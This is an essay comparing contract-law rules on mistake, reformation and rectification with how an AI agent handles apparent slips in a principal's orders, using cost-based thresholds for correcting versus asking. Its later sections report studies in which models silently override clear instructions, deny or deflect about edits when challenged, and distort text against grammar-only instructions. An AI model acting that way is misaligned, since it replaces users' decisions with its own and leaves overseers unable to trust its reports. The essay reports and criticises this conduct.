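German law follows the shared meaning when there is one and allows cancellation when there is not. This seems better than using any of the three approaches alone, because people who understood each other do not need a court order to confirm what they meant, and a supplier who innocently relied on the figure does not bear the loss from the office's typing error.

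UNIDROIT's *Chapter 4* also puts common intention ahead of literal meaning, but the official comment warns against overestimating the principle. Businesses seldom use words in a wholly unusual sense. If they do and a dispute arises, it is extremely difficult to prove that both had the same sense in mind. A supplier who understood an order for 100 to mean 10, but would rather sell 100, can deny having understood it that way.

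### An order with no opposing party

An AI agent that takes orders from one principal has no such motive, because it gains nothing by holding the manager to the word "newer" when she meant "older". One could therefore argue that following the shared meaning suits an agent better than reformation does. Her actual meaning would govern as soon as the agent understood it, without an earlier agreement or a formal change to the text.

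German law offers some support for this. Certain declarations, such as wills, take effect without reaching any particular recipient. Klein explains that because nobody is entitled to rely on the wording, only the author's real intention counts, and a judge may consider any evidence of it, even evidence that no reader of the document could have seen. An order to an agent has a recipient, but the recipient's own interests don't need protecting.

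The same reasoning makes literal compliance harder to defend. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH 1987) held that an intention the other party should have recognised takes precedence over ordinary usage. By that standard, if a careful reader would have seen what the manager meant, an agent that deletes last night's backup because the order said "newer" has not followed the order.

The argument is most convincing when the principal and the agent share a private vocabulary. Suppose the manager calls the weekly backups "the archive", although the company also has a folder named "Archive" that contains signed contracts. Every month for a year she has told the agent to clear the archive, and it has deleted old weekly backups and sent her a list. When she gives the order again, the agent should delete the old backups and leave the contracts alone. She has made no error for it to correct, and asking what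 she meant would waste her time. UNIDROIT gives a similar example, in which a Canadian manufacturer has always priced its lenses for an American retailer in Canadian dollars. If it then makes an offer in "dollars", the offer is in Canadian dollars.

However, other people may read the same words. If the manager forwards her order to a colleague whose own agent has never cleared the archive, that agent may delete the contracts. Teaching material from Universität Trier makes an exception to the shared-meaning rule where third parties' interests deserve protection. Under the French Code, as Cartwright and colleagues translate it, people who hide a secret contract behind an apparent one cannot use the secret one against outsiders.

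In a 2008 case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also put the parties' shared meaning ahead of the contract's wording. The buyer and seller of an office building had both understood the sale to include the whole of a garden. The contract listed only the seller's plot, but 1,000 square metres of the garden lay on a neighbouring plot that the seller did not own. The court held that the seller had sold the entire garden. The seller therefore owed all of it to the buyer, but the owner of the neighbouring plot did not lose the land through their agreement.

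An agent can avoid much of this trouble by using ordinary words when it passes on an order. In its log, for example, it should write "deleted weekly backups", not "cleared the archive". Once an outsider has acted in good faith on the principal's words, her private meaning is no longer decisive. If the agent has ordered 100 boxes from a supplier and then learns that she wanted 10, it should tell her at once so that she can cancel, though she should expect to pay for any van the supplier has hired for the delivery.

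A more serious objection is that a meaning is shared only if the agent has understood correctly. The Reichsgericht could compare what the buyer and seller had each understood, but an agent about to act knows only its own understanding. Klein mentions a wholesaler who offers a shopkeeper "a lot" of eggs at one mark each. The shopkeeper realises the price must be wrong but does not know whether a lot is 10 eggs or 12. He guesses 12, which happens to be what the wholesaler meant. Under the German rule they have a contract for 12 eggs, since both had the same number in mind.

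An agent choosing between "older" and "keep" as the correction to the backup order is in the shopkeeper's position. If it guesses "older" and is right, it has carried out her order, and nothing needed rewriting. If it is wrong, it has deleted files she never asked it to touch. The shared-meaning rule lets a judge decide afterwards what the order meant, but the agent can't use it to check its guess before acting.

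This limits the argument against reformation. Courts demand strong proof before they rewrite a contract, partly to protect the party who relies on the text and partly because the judge may be wrong about what the parties agreed. When an agent serves a single principal, there may be nobody relying on the text, but the agent can still be wrong about what the principal meant.

The agent can reduce that risk by stating its understanding before it acts. French law similarly requires most online sellers to let consumers check the details and total price of an order, and correct any errors, before confirming it. The agent should name the files the manager would lose rather than just repeat her word "newer". If the seller in 1916 had asked "So you want Haakjöringsköd?", the buyer would have said yes whichever animal he had in mind, and an agent that asks about the "newer" files may likewise get a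 yes whichever files the manager means.

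## How sure one must be before correcting

An agent that suspects "newer" is a slip for "older" has to decide how sure it must be before making the correction. American judges face the same decision when asked to reform a contract, and they generally require clear and convincing evidence. That standard is higher than "more likely than not", which is used in most civil cases, and lower than "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is used in criminal trials.

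### Why a probable mistake is not enough

New York's leading case is *Chimart Associates v. Paul* (1986). *Commercial division update* (Hall and Archer, 2023) quotes the state's highest court warning that someone who regrets a written contract may "falsely claim the existence of a different, oral contract". The court applied a "heavy presumption" that a carefully prepared, signed document expresses what the parties meant. To overcome it, a claimant must show both a mistake and "exactly what was really agreed".

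The presumption makes sense because a signed text is itself strong evidence. The people who signed it had a chance to read it, and in a large deal their lawyers have usually argued over the words. Testimony against the text comes later, from people whose interests may affect what they remember. A New York court has also noted that witnesses die and memories fail.

A high standard also protects people outside the dispute. If judges readily rewrote contracts, people could not rely on a signature and would gain little by putting a deal in writing. In *Moore v. Vandermast*, the Supreme Court of California connected the high standard with the parol evidence rule, which normally stops people from using outside evidence to contradict a final written contract. Reformation is an exception to that rule, so courts want more than a slight balance of evidence before they allow it.

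Claimants do sometimes succeed. Hall and Archer describe investors who held warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. One sentence of the draft contract lowered the investors' price if the company sold shares to others for less. The next sentence let the investors buy more shares after any adjustment under "the immediately preceding sentence". Late in the negotiations, the parties inserted a sentence between these two to cover shares the company gave away, so the cross-reference pointed to the wrong sentence.

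After a trial, the judge changed "sentence" to "sentences". The parties had agreed early on to a kind of protection that included both adjustments, the earlier draft had the reference in the right place, and the judge found no evidence from the time supporting the company's reading. A developer can make the same mistake by adding a line to an agent's standing instructions just above "the previous rule does not apply to refunds", because "the previous rule" then refers to the new line.

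### Ten days short

A Delaware case shows what happens when the evidence is mixed. Ari Greenberg and his brother Benji sold their marketing company to RateGain, an Indian software firm, in June 2019, and both stayed on as employees. Ari's contract gave him 1,000 stock options, which under Indian law could not vest for a year. It also let the company dismiss him at any time after 31 March 2020 if it missed its financial targets. The company missed them, and his job ended on 1 June 2020, ten days before the options would have vested.

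He asked for reformation, and he had some evidence for it. His adviser had reported that RateGain agreed to give him the "same equity as Benji", and Benji's contract put off any such dismissal until June 2020. RateGain's executives had also told the brothers that the options were "guaranteed to vest".

Vice Chancellor David (2026), in *Ari Greenberg v. RateGain Adara, Inc*, refused to reform the contract. In Delaware, clear and convincing evidence must make a claim "highly probable, reasonably certain, and free from serious doubt". Ari's lawyers had not asked for the same terms as Benji's. They had proposed keeping Ari on the payroll without duties until the options were his. RateGain struck that out, inserted the March date in a marked-up draft and called the draft final. Ari's side accepted it the same day. The change was on the first page of a two-page contract.

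David found that RateGain's negotiator understood his own proposal, so Ari would probably have lost under an ordinary civil standard too. The higher standard may have mattered more in another Delaware case, in which the sellers of a business wanted to change the dates of the period used to calculate a later payment. The judge acknowledged some evidence for their version but held that it was not enough.

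### One standard or two

English judges ask only whether a mistake is more likely than not. But the document is itself good evidence of what the parties meant, so a claimant who contradicts it needs convincing proof. Simonds J used the words "convincing proof" in an older case, quoted in a speech from the UK Supreme Court (2013). In *FSHC*, the case about the two deeds that went further than intended, Leggatt LJ also gave a policy reason. According to *Rectification*, he said that such a claim "should be difficult to prove" out of respect for the final written terms.

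The English and American rules often lead to the same result. Under both, a claimant starts from a low probability of mistake, but the American rule also requires him to reach a higher one. Suppose that one signed contract in 200 misstates the deal on some point, and that the claimant produces emails 100 times as likely to exist if there was a mistake as if there wasn't. The odds of a mistake rise from 1 to 199 to 100 to 199, or about 33%. He would need evidence about twice as strong to reach 50%, and about six times as strong to reach a higher threshold such as 75%.

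An AI agent should treat the manager's words as evidence of what she meant when it estimates the probability that she made a slip. How high that probability must be before the agent corrects the instruction is a separate question, which depends on how much harm a wrong correction or a missed one would do. If the agent also raised the threshold just because the words were good evidence, it would count them twice.

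A hurried order is also weaker evidence of what its author meant than a negotiated contract is. If one in five orders as odd as the backup order is a slip, the agent starts with a 20% probability that this one is a slip. Evidence only 12 times as likely if the order is a slip as if it isn't would raise that probability to 75%.

### What judges mean in percentages

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Weinstein published a survey of ten federal judges in his district about the probability that each standard of proof requires. Eight put the clear and convincing evidence standard between 60% and 75%. Another called it "elusive and unhelpful", and the last could not express it as a number.

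McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, put the question to all federal judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) covers a later survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who answered between 2007 and 2012. The averages hardly changed:

| Standard | McCauliff | *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing | 75.0% | 73.4% |
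| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% |

Judges differed a good deal. In the later survey, the standard deviation for clear and convincing evidence was 10.6 percentage points, so two judges could easily have been 20 points apart. Nobody asked them about reformation, and "free from serious doubt" sounds stricter than a standard that allows a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Still, 75% has become a convenient figure, and Vars uses it in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof* to analyse disputes over whether people were mentally fit to make their wills.

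Some judges told McCauliff that they don't think in percentages and that the standards call for judgments of quality, not quantity. A dissenting judge in a 2004 robbery case called quantification "a search for fool's gold". But *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews experiments on how well jurors understand the three standards. When researchers defined the standards only in words, stricter ones did not have the intended effect on verdicts. When they gave numbers, plaintiffs won less often as the standard rose. If people respond to verbal standards this way, a developer who tells an agent to correct only mistakes it is "confident" about should not assume that the word will set a consistent threshold.

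### From costs to a threshold

One can also derive the threshold from what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a particular correction is what the principal meant. Let *W* be the loss if the agent makes that correction and is wrong, and *L* the loss if it follows the words and they were a slip. If the agent cannot ask, it compares two expected losses:

- Correcting: (1 − *p*) × *W*
- Literal compliance: *p* × *L*

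Correcting is better when *p*, the probability that the apparent slip is real, is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*), where *W* is the harm of a false correction and *L* is the harm of leaving a real slip uncorrected. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A threshold of 75% implies that a false correction is three times as bad as leaving a slip uncorrected, and 90% implies that it is nine times as bad. Doerfler's complaint about requiring statutory errors to be "absolutely clear" is, in effect, that courts have never justified such a large ratio.

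In a contract dispute, the parties' own losses do not account for a ratio of three. Wrongly giving Ari Greenberg his options would have cost RateGain about as much as wrongly refusing them would have cost him. The extra weight must come mainly from the harm to other people who need to rely on what they sign. That harm is smaller when one manager gives one order to her own agent, though she too needs to know that her words will usually have their ordinary effect.

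The U.S. Supreme Court explicitly weighed such losses in a 1982 case on ending parents' rights to their children, which McCauliff discusses. The majority thought wrongly ending those rights was worse than wrongly preserving them, because the parents would lose all chance of a home with the child, while a child left in care might still find a new family later. It therefore required clear and convincing evidence. The dissenting justices disagreed with the majority about the losses and would have accepted the ordinary civil standard.

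Unlike a judge, an agent can often ask the principal. Asking has a downside *c*, which includes the principal's time and the delay. The agent should correct without asking only if (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *c*, which means that *p* must be greater than 1 − *c*/*W*.

*L* does not appear in that second formula. However disastrous following the words would be, that is a reason to avoid following them, but it does not justify acting on a guess when the agent could ask.

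Suppose wrongly deleting the recent backups would cost the company $500,000, wrongly deleting the old ones would cost $20,000, and asking the manager would take $20 of her time. The agent is 95% sure she meant "older".

| Course | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Delete the recent backups, as written | 95% × $500,000 = $475,000 |
| Delete the old backups | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| Ask first | $20 |

Asking is far better than correcting, and correcting is far better than obeying. If the agent couldn't ask, it should correct the instruction when the chance of a slip is above $20,000 ÷ $520,000, or about 4%. Since it can ask, it should correct without asking only if that chance is above 1 − $20 ÷ $20,000, or 99.9%. It should follow the words without asking only if the chance is below $20 ÷ $500,000, or one in 25,000.

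The 4% figure applies only if the agent has to delete one set of backups or the other. It looks reckless because an agent that was 95% sure the manager meant what she wrote would still delete the set she didn't name. Normally the agent can leave both sets alone until the manager returns. If the extra storage costs $50, waiting is like asking a question that costs $50, and the agent should correct the instruction only if *p* is above 99.75%.

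The first formula also assumes that the manager meant either the literal instruction or the correction. The manager may instead have meant "keep all backups newer than 30 days", in which case both deletions are wrong. The second formula already allows for this, because 1 − *p* includes every way the correction could be wrong.

The losses also depend on the facts. If the recent backups are infected, losing the old ones could also cost $500,000. The threshold for correcting the instruction would then be 50% if the AI couldn't ask what was meant, and 99.996% if it could.

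### Small errors and reversible ones

Now suppose the manager asks the agent to open "Q3_bugdet.xlsx", and the folder contains only "Q3_budget.xlsx". If the agent opens that file and she wanted another, she closes it and gives the right name, which wastes perhaps $1 of her time. An error message or a question would waste $2 each. With *W* at $1 and *c* at $2, 1 − *c*/*W* is negative, so asking is never worthwhile. Frequent questions may also teach her to approve everything. The agent therefore only needs to compare correcting with literal compliance, and it should open the file if it is more than one-third sure that she meant that one.

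The agent should ask about the same typing error if the manager wants it to email the file to a customer. Sending the wrong spreadsheet might reveal confidential prices and cost $5,000. The threshold for correcting the error without asking then rises to 99.96%, even though the misspelling is no harder to interpret.

Reversibility matters because *W* and *L* should include only the harm that remains after someone has tried to undo the error. Suppose the agent moves the old backups to a holding area instead of deleting them, and restoring them would cost $30. If the manager were certain to notice a false correction in time, *W* would fall from $20,000 to $30, and the threshold would fall from 99.9% to 33%.

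However, she may not notice. If there is a 90% chance that she does, the expected loss from a false correction is 90% × $30 plus 10% × $20,000, or $2,027, and the threshold is still 99%. If the chance is 99.9%, the loss is about $50 and the threshold is 60%. Much of an action's reversibility therefore depends on reporting it prominently. An agent gains little by moving the files if it mentions the move on page six of a weekly log. The holding area also has a drawback if the manager wanted to free disk space, since the files still take up room.

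A holding area for the recent backups would reduce *L* in the same way. Following an order that turned out to be a slip would do less harm, and a manager with an unusual but genuine reason would get what she asked for sooner.

### Whether the agent's probability can be trusted

These calculations depend on an accurate estimate of *p*. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman tested how well language models can work out one part of a contract from the rest. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described a dispute that the term would settle. They then offered the models four possible versions of the term, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

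In the first experiment, which used three contracts, members of the public chose the right version 55% of the time, lawyers and judges 59%, and six language models 88%. The models then chose correctly for 87% of 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the U.S. securities regulator in 2026. Two of the six models had published training cut-off dates, and they were just as accurate on contracts filed after those dates, so their results did not come simply from memorized text.

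An 87% success rate would easily justify opening a file whose name was misspelt, but the errors matter more when correcting slips. The parties had signed all the hidden terms. If an agent had replaced each term with what the surrounding text led it to expect, it would have changed about 90 of the 714 terms the models were asked to predict, and all of those changes would have been wrong unless some of the original terms were slips. A real agent has the advantage of seeing the words it is considering changing, which the models in the experiment could not.

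The average also overstates the models' accuracy on unusual or heavily negotiated terms. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term followed the usual practice for such contracts, but only 59.8% of the time when the parties had reversed that practice. Arbel and Hoffman used a model to sort the terms into these groups, and they call the comparison suggestive. The models got 98% of the terms right in promissory notes, which are fairly standard, but only 61% of those on indemnification, where parties bargain over who pays for a loss.

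An agent will mostly suspect errors in unusual instructions, and those are where the models' predictions were most often wrong. For example, an order to delete the newest backups after an infection reverses the usual practice of keeping them, as the contract terms that misled the models also reversed usual practice.

Lawyers made similar errors. One contract let a bottle maker charge a customer for stock it had produced based on the customer's forecast. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* reports that only 37.5% of the lawyers got this right, compared with 61.6% of the public, because many lawyers expected the customer to owe money only for signed orders, as is usual in such contracts.

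Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the models were using the contracts at all by rewriting the three from the first experiment to favour the other side. The models still tended to give the original answers, and accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 68% when they had no contract. The text evidently informed their answers a good deal, but it did not easily override their expectations about typical deals.

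When a second model checks the first, their agreement is useful evidence, but much weaker than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. All six models missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Across pairs of models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.54. If two models were each wrong 12.6% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 1.6% of cases. With a correlation of 0.54, both would be wrong in about 7.5% of cases, so the second model would be wrong about 60% of the time when the first was. Arbel and Hoffman accept that a panel of models does not amount to independent verification.

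The models can also agree on a wrong answer. In 84 runs, they correctly concluded that the bottle maker could charge for its stock, but when asked how much, they chose a wrong answer every time. They chose the same wrong answer in 81 of those runs. They apparently relied on a price list at the front of the contract.

An agent might avoid the problem if it could accurately estimate how likely it was to be wrong. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true. A model could make many errors and still be well calibrated if it gave low probabilities in the cases it got wrong.

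It is not even clear how to measure a model's confidence. Arbel and Hoffman discuss Choi, a critic of using language models to interpret legal texts, who measured the models' confidence in two ways. For one legal question, one measure implied that rewording the question would reverse the model's verdict at least 28% of the time, while the other implied 3.5% at most. Arbel and Hoffman also cite Wang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that in more than 60% of cases a model's written answer differed from the one its first-word probabilities seemed to favour. They reply that people are inconsistent too and that researchers can at least measure a model's uncertainty. That is a fair defence of using models as one source of evidence in court, where the other side can challenge them, but an agent about to delete files needs an accurate measure of its confidence.

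Very high thresholds are especially hard to test. Even if a model made no errors in 119 cases, a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 2.5%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 cases without an error, all similar to those the agent will face. If an agent claims to be 99.9% sure about the backups but is right only 97% of the time, correcting has an expected loss of $600, 30 times the cost of asking.

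Poor calibration hardly matters for the misspelt file name, because an agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time is still far above the one-third threshold. Developers can therefore let agents rely on their own estimates for small, reversible corrections, and require them to ask first when a wrong correction would do serious harm, whatever probability they report. Financial exchanges also use fixed numerical limits rather than estimates of what a trader meant.

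### Who has to prove the mistake

A threshold sets how much evidence the agent needs, but not who bears the consequences when that evidence is missing. In contract cases, the person who wants to depart from the words bears them. In *659 Chestnut v. Parke*, a borrower said that its loan documents contained the wrong terms. The Delaware courts ruled for the bank because the borrower had not offered clear and convincing evidence that the bank's loan committee, whose knowledge was what counted, had agreed to anything else. Similarly, if a manager's colleague tells the agent that the manager "must have meant older", the agent has evidence of what the colleague thinks, but only indirect evidence of what the manager meant.

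Putting the burden of proof on whoever seeks a correction also guards against corrections that merely suit that person. Hall and Archer describe a clothing shop that had to close during the Covid pandemic and asked a court to reform its lease so that it would owe no rent. The shop lost because the lease mentioned government closures and still required rent, and the shop had no good evidence of a different agreement. In a 2005 decision from the New York courts, the judges refused to release a party from the terms of a lease renewal it had drafted itself.

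A correction can make an AI agent's work easier, even though the agent has no rent to save. Suppose the manager orders it to test all 1,200 stored backups by restoring each one, which will take four days. Last year the company tested only 120. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly may be too ready to decide that the manager typed an extra zero. It should be more suspicious of a correction that shortens its task than of one that lengthens it, and it should not treat the lack of an explanation for the larger number as proof that the manager meant 120.

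The agent can make its reasoning easier to check by recording the original words, the proposed correction and the evidence for it before acting. In his first complaint, Ari Greenberg said that the parties had forgotten to move a date when the sale closed ten days late. Two years later he dropped that explanation and said RateGain had inserted the dismissal clause by mistake. David observed that people who had really reached an understanding should know what it was before they develop a theory in litigation, but did not treat the change as decisive. If an agent first cites the backup policy to explain its correction, then cites a lack of disk space when the manager objects, the manager has reason to doubt both explanations.

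## Telling a slip from an unwise choice

Even when an agent correctly predicts that an order will turn out badly, the order may contain no slip to correct. If a manager orders 100 boxes of paper, means 100, and then finds that they block the fire exit, she has made an unwise choice. An agent that quietly ordered 10 instead would have replaced her decision with its own.

Psychologists who study human error make a similar distinction. In the early 1980s, Donald Norman called an error a slip when someone does something other than what he intended, and a mistake when he does what he intended but the intention was wrong. James Reason built on this in *Human Error* (1990), which separates failures in carrying out a plan from failures in the plan itself. A man who means to drive to the shops on a Saturday but heads for his office out of habit has made a slip. If he takes the motorway because he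 expects it to be clear, and then sits in traffic, the plan was at fault.

These terms do not fit instructions exactly. People sometimes type the word they planned to type but are wrong about what it means, like the merchants who wrote "Haakjöringsköd" for whale meat. In an instruction, this would still be a slip, because the word fails to express their meaning. English law treats such cases the same way. Asplin quotes the UK Supreme Court, which explained in the metro workers' case that a document may need rectifying even if it contains exactly the words its authors intended, because a court would give those words a meaning the authors did not have in mind. In the same passage, the court limits rectification to mistakes in documents and excludes mistakes in the transactions they record. This distinction is much the same as the one between a slip and an unwise choice.

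An order contains a slip when its words fail to convey what the author meant them to convey, such as which files to delete or how many boxes to buy. Everyone who gives an order also wants it to go well. If that broader intention counted, every unwise choice would be a slip, and an agent could rewrite any order it thought was bad.

### The chalets at Oxwich

The tenants who lost *Arnold v Britton* had neighbours with much better terms. According to the UK Supreme Court summary, Oxwich Leisure Park has 91 chalets, let on very similar 99-year leases with a service charge that began at £90. In the first 70 leases the charge rose by 10% every three years. In the last 21 it rose by 10% every year, and four of the earlier leases later switched to yearly increases. For a charge that started in 1980, the interval makes this difference:

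| Increase of 10% | Average yearly rise | Charge in 2015 | Charge in 2072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 3.2% | £257 | £1,570 |
| Every year | 10% | Over £2,500 | Over £550,000 |

A reader comparing the two clauses might suspect that a typist had left out the word "three". Most of the justices found nothing significantly wrong with the wording. A fixed charge with a fixed increase made sense, because both sides expected costs to rise and wanted to avoid arguing over the bill. The clause was also a gamble on inflation. If prices had kept rising by 12% a year, the charge would have shrunk in real terms and the landlord would have lost out.

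The justices held that commercial common sense depends on how matters looked, or could have looked, when the parties made the contract, not on what happened afterwards. By contrast, the solar-farm formula that the Court of Appeal corrected in *MonSolar* was irrational from the day the parties signed it.

The four switched leases are harder to explain. Those tenants agreed to yearly increases between 1998 and 2002, when inflation was around 3%. Their old clause had almost exactly kept pace with prices, but under the new one the charge would double in real terms about every ten and a half years. The court called this extraordinary but enforced it. A gamble on inflation can't explain the change, and the problem was foreseeable at the time. But the parties had changed the interval, so the new one is hard to treat as a typing error. The tenants may not have done the calculation, or may have had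 poor advice, but neither would mean that the words failed to record what they agreed.

Lord Carnwath's dissent is strongest on the purpose of the charge. The clause described it as a "proportionate part" of the landlord's spending on things like roads, drains and lawns, and a charge of £550,000 plainly bears no relation to that spending. He thought the figure might be only an upper limit. That reading would have made the clause sensible, but the tenants had promised to pay the figure itself.

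### Caravans around the mineshafts

The purpose was much easier to see in *Westfield Park v Harworth*, which concerned the sale of land around two old mineshafts. The buyer wanted the land for static caravans, but the danger zone, which the Coal Authority called a "zone of influence", reached 27 metres from each shaft. Asplin recounts that the parties therefore cut the price from £3 million to £2.6 million. The buyer promised up to £400,000 more if the Authority confirmed in writing within a year that the zone "is reduced".

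In September 2022 the Authority agreed to allow caravans anywhere except on the shafts' protective caps, which had a radius of 3.66 metres. Its letter described the zone as reduced for caravans. But when the buyer's solicitor asked for confirmation, an official replied that there was essentially one zone, still 27 metres in radius, and that the smaller circle was an exclusion zone inside it. The seller's claim for £399,989.06 failed.

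The trial judge thought a literal reading absurd, partly because another clause banned caravans within the zone. He took this ban to cover the original 27 metres for ever, even if the Authority abolished the zone. Asplin LJ agreed that such a ban would make no sense, but found nothing tying the ban to the original boundary. If the zone shrank, the banned area would shrink with it, and the contract would work as written. On her reading, too, the ban was still in force, because the Authority had not reduced the zone. She also recalled an earlier warning that a clause may be a negotiated compromise or something one side agreed to against its own interest.

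The seller's side had proposed measuring the payment by area because it thought caravan pitches would be hard to quantify. The clause carried out that plan accurately, but the plan did not allow for the Authority permitting caravans without redrawing the zone. In Reason's terms, this was a planning failure. RPC's *Court of Appeal restates the approach to contractual interpretation* (2026) draws a useful lesson for anyone writing instructions, which is to cover the outcome they want as well as the means they foresee.

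Suppose a manager tells her agent to pay a supplier once customs marks a shipment "cleared". Customs instead releases the goods under a temporary permit without changing the shipment's status. She probably wanted to pay when she could sell the goods, and now she can. But "cleared" was not a slip for "released". The agent should tell her what happened and ask whether to pay. She can change the condition in a minute, whereas the seller in *Westfield* needed the buyer's consent.

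### What the author would say on seeing the words

A useful way to tell a slip from an unwise choice is to imagine showing the author her words as soon as she has written them, before they have had any effect. If she had made a slip, she would say that she meant something else, whereas she would stand by an unwise choice and regret it only later. For example, a tenant at Oxwich in 1980 would have agreed that his charge rose by 10% a year, and the seller in *Westfield* would have recognised the formula that its own side had proposed.

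Showing the manager a list of the files that her order would delete helps her spot a slip, but if the agent also describes every distant consequence, she may just change her mind. If the tenant of 1980 had seen his charge for 2072, he might well have protested that he never meant that, and so might the people who signed the solar-farm lease if they had seen the final rent.

Correcting a slip restores what the author already had in mind, while undoing an unwise choice takes a new decision. If asked what they had meant, the parties to the solar-farm lease could have answered at once that the rent was supposed to keep up with prices. The chalet tenant had no other figure in mind, so he would have had to decide what he was now willing to accept, perhaps 5% or a cap, and persuade the landlord to agree.

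The manager's reply can help the agent tell which it was. If she answers "10, of course", the order for 100 boxes was a slip. If she starts working out how many boxes would fit in the storeroom, she is making a new decision. The difference can also affect other people. Under German law, she may be able to cancel an order with a supplier because she typed the wrong number, but generally not because she changed her mind. The agent should not tell the supplier that she mistyped if she only changed her mind.

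Another useful test is whether the correction depends on facts that the author could not have known when she wrote. If she orders 100 boxes on Monday and the price halves on Tuesday, the order was sound when she gave it, and the lower price does not make "100" a slip. Later events may still reveal an error that was there all along, as a strange first bill can reveal a faulty formula, so the agent has to ask whether the new fact made the order bad or only drew attention to an existing error. The test works in one direction only. A correction that depends on hindsight does not correct a slip, but as the four switched leases show, a choice can be foolish from the start and still not be a slip.

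### When a model expects regret

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 addresses regret in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces. OpenAI warns there against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks only immediate approval. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that replaces the user's judgment with the model's. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think.

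OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model can point out the risk and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the ...". The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies following instructions, even where some people would disagree with the result, on the grounds that OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

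The passage does not explain how to tell a prediction of regret from an inference about meaning. Both are guesses about someone's mind, but they depend on different evidence. Suppose the angry email contains "I am now resigning", and its writer told a colleague an hour earlier that he would never resign. That is evidence that he meant "not". People often regret angry emails, but that is evidence only of how he may feel tomorrow. An agent could sensibly ask about both, but only changing "now" to "not" would correct a slip. If he confirms that he meant "not" and still wants to send the email tonight, the agent should send it.

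### Silent overrides

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured how often models change instructions that contain no slip. He gave 15 models the same 145 business tasks in 12 areas, for 2,175 runs. The instructions were lawful and clear, such as to draft payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or to write a personnel policy. A model was supposed to write what the user asked for or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. It committed a silent override if it weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

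| Model | Silent overrides | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 of 145 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 145 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 of 145 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 of 145 | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models together | 71 of 1,595 | 4.5% |

These rates are shares of all scheduled runs. Among completed runs, they rise to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable. In legal work, the two Claude models together overrode 70.8% of orders, compared with 19.9% for the other 13 models. In a category covering human resources, the figures were 66.7% and 5.1%. With about 12 tasks in each area, the Claude figure for any one area comes from only about two dozen runs, so the overall gap between the Claude models and the others is more reliable than the ranking of areas.

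The results depend heavily on the grading. If the user asks for payment within 90 days and the model writes 30, any grader would call it an override. If the model adds "where the law permits" to a personnel policy, graders may disagree about whether it weakened the instruction or drafted the policy competently. Such phrases are common in legal documents, which may partly explain why both groups of models had high override rates there.

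The study's author co-founded Writer, a company that sells its own language models to businesses, so he has a commercial interest in how its competitors perform. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, but someone without that interest should grade the same drafts before a buyer relies on the exact rates.

The answers to AlShikh's follow-up questions are harder to interpret. When he challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns, the model admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of them, and deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats in 20%. Models often agree with a user who accuses them of something, so an admission under pressure is weak evidence of why the model made the change. The denials are more troubling in practice, because a manager who asks whether a draft follows her instructions needs a true answer.

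Other experiments also found changes that nobody requested. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits, an instruction that permits fixing slips and nothing else. In a separate study with human writers, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, presented the exact opposite of a document's claim without any warning. The model's version may have been more accurate than the document's, but its instructions were to report only what the document stated.

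A model can also steer a decision while appearing to leave it to the user. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that six models could argue either side of a question on request with almost no trace of their own view, but their own positions shaped their advice when a user asked for help deciding. An agent's question could have the same effect. "Did you mean the usual 10?" makes it easy for a busy manager to say yes, while "Do you want 100 boxes, or did you mean 10?" makes it easier for her to keep her own number.

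### Stepping in openly

There is a good case for intervening when an order would do serious harm, even if it contains no slip. People agree to terms without calculating what they will owe, and a warning about compound growth might have saved some of the Oxwich tenants a lot of money. The harm may also fall on people who had no say, such as employees endangered by a policy. An agent that spoke up only about slips would miss some of the cases where a warning is most useful.

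But the agent can warn the principal, or openly decline all or part of the task, without claiming that she wrote the wrong words. The law can also deal with bad bargains openly. Gatehouse Chambers' *Arnold v Britton and commercial common sense* (2015) explains that when service charges vary with the landlord's costs, a 1985 statute requires tenants in England and Wales to pay them only if they are reasonable. The case revealed a gap in that protection, because the chalet charges were fixed in advance. Parliament can close such a gap with a new limit that landlords can see and argue against. A judge who declares that "year" meant "three years" also improves the tenants' bargain, but does so by misstating what they agreed to.

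Calling an objection a correction also misleads the principal. If the agent tells her that it corrected an error, she will look for a typing mistake and may never hear the actual objection, which she might have been able to answer. An agent that is allowed to call its objections corrections also has an incentive to find doubt in clear instructions, and it will demand less evidence of a slip the more it dislikes an order.

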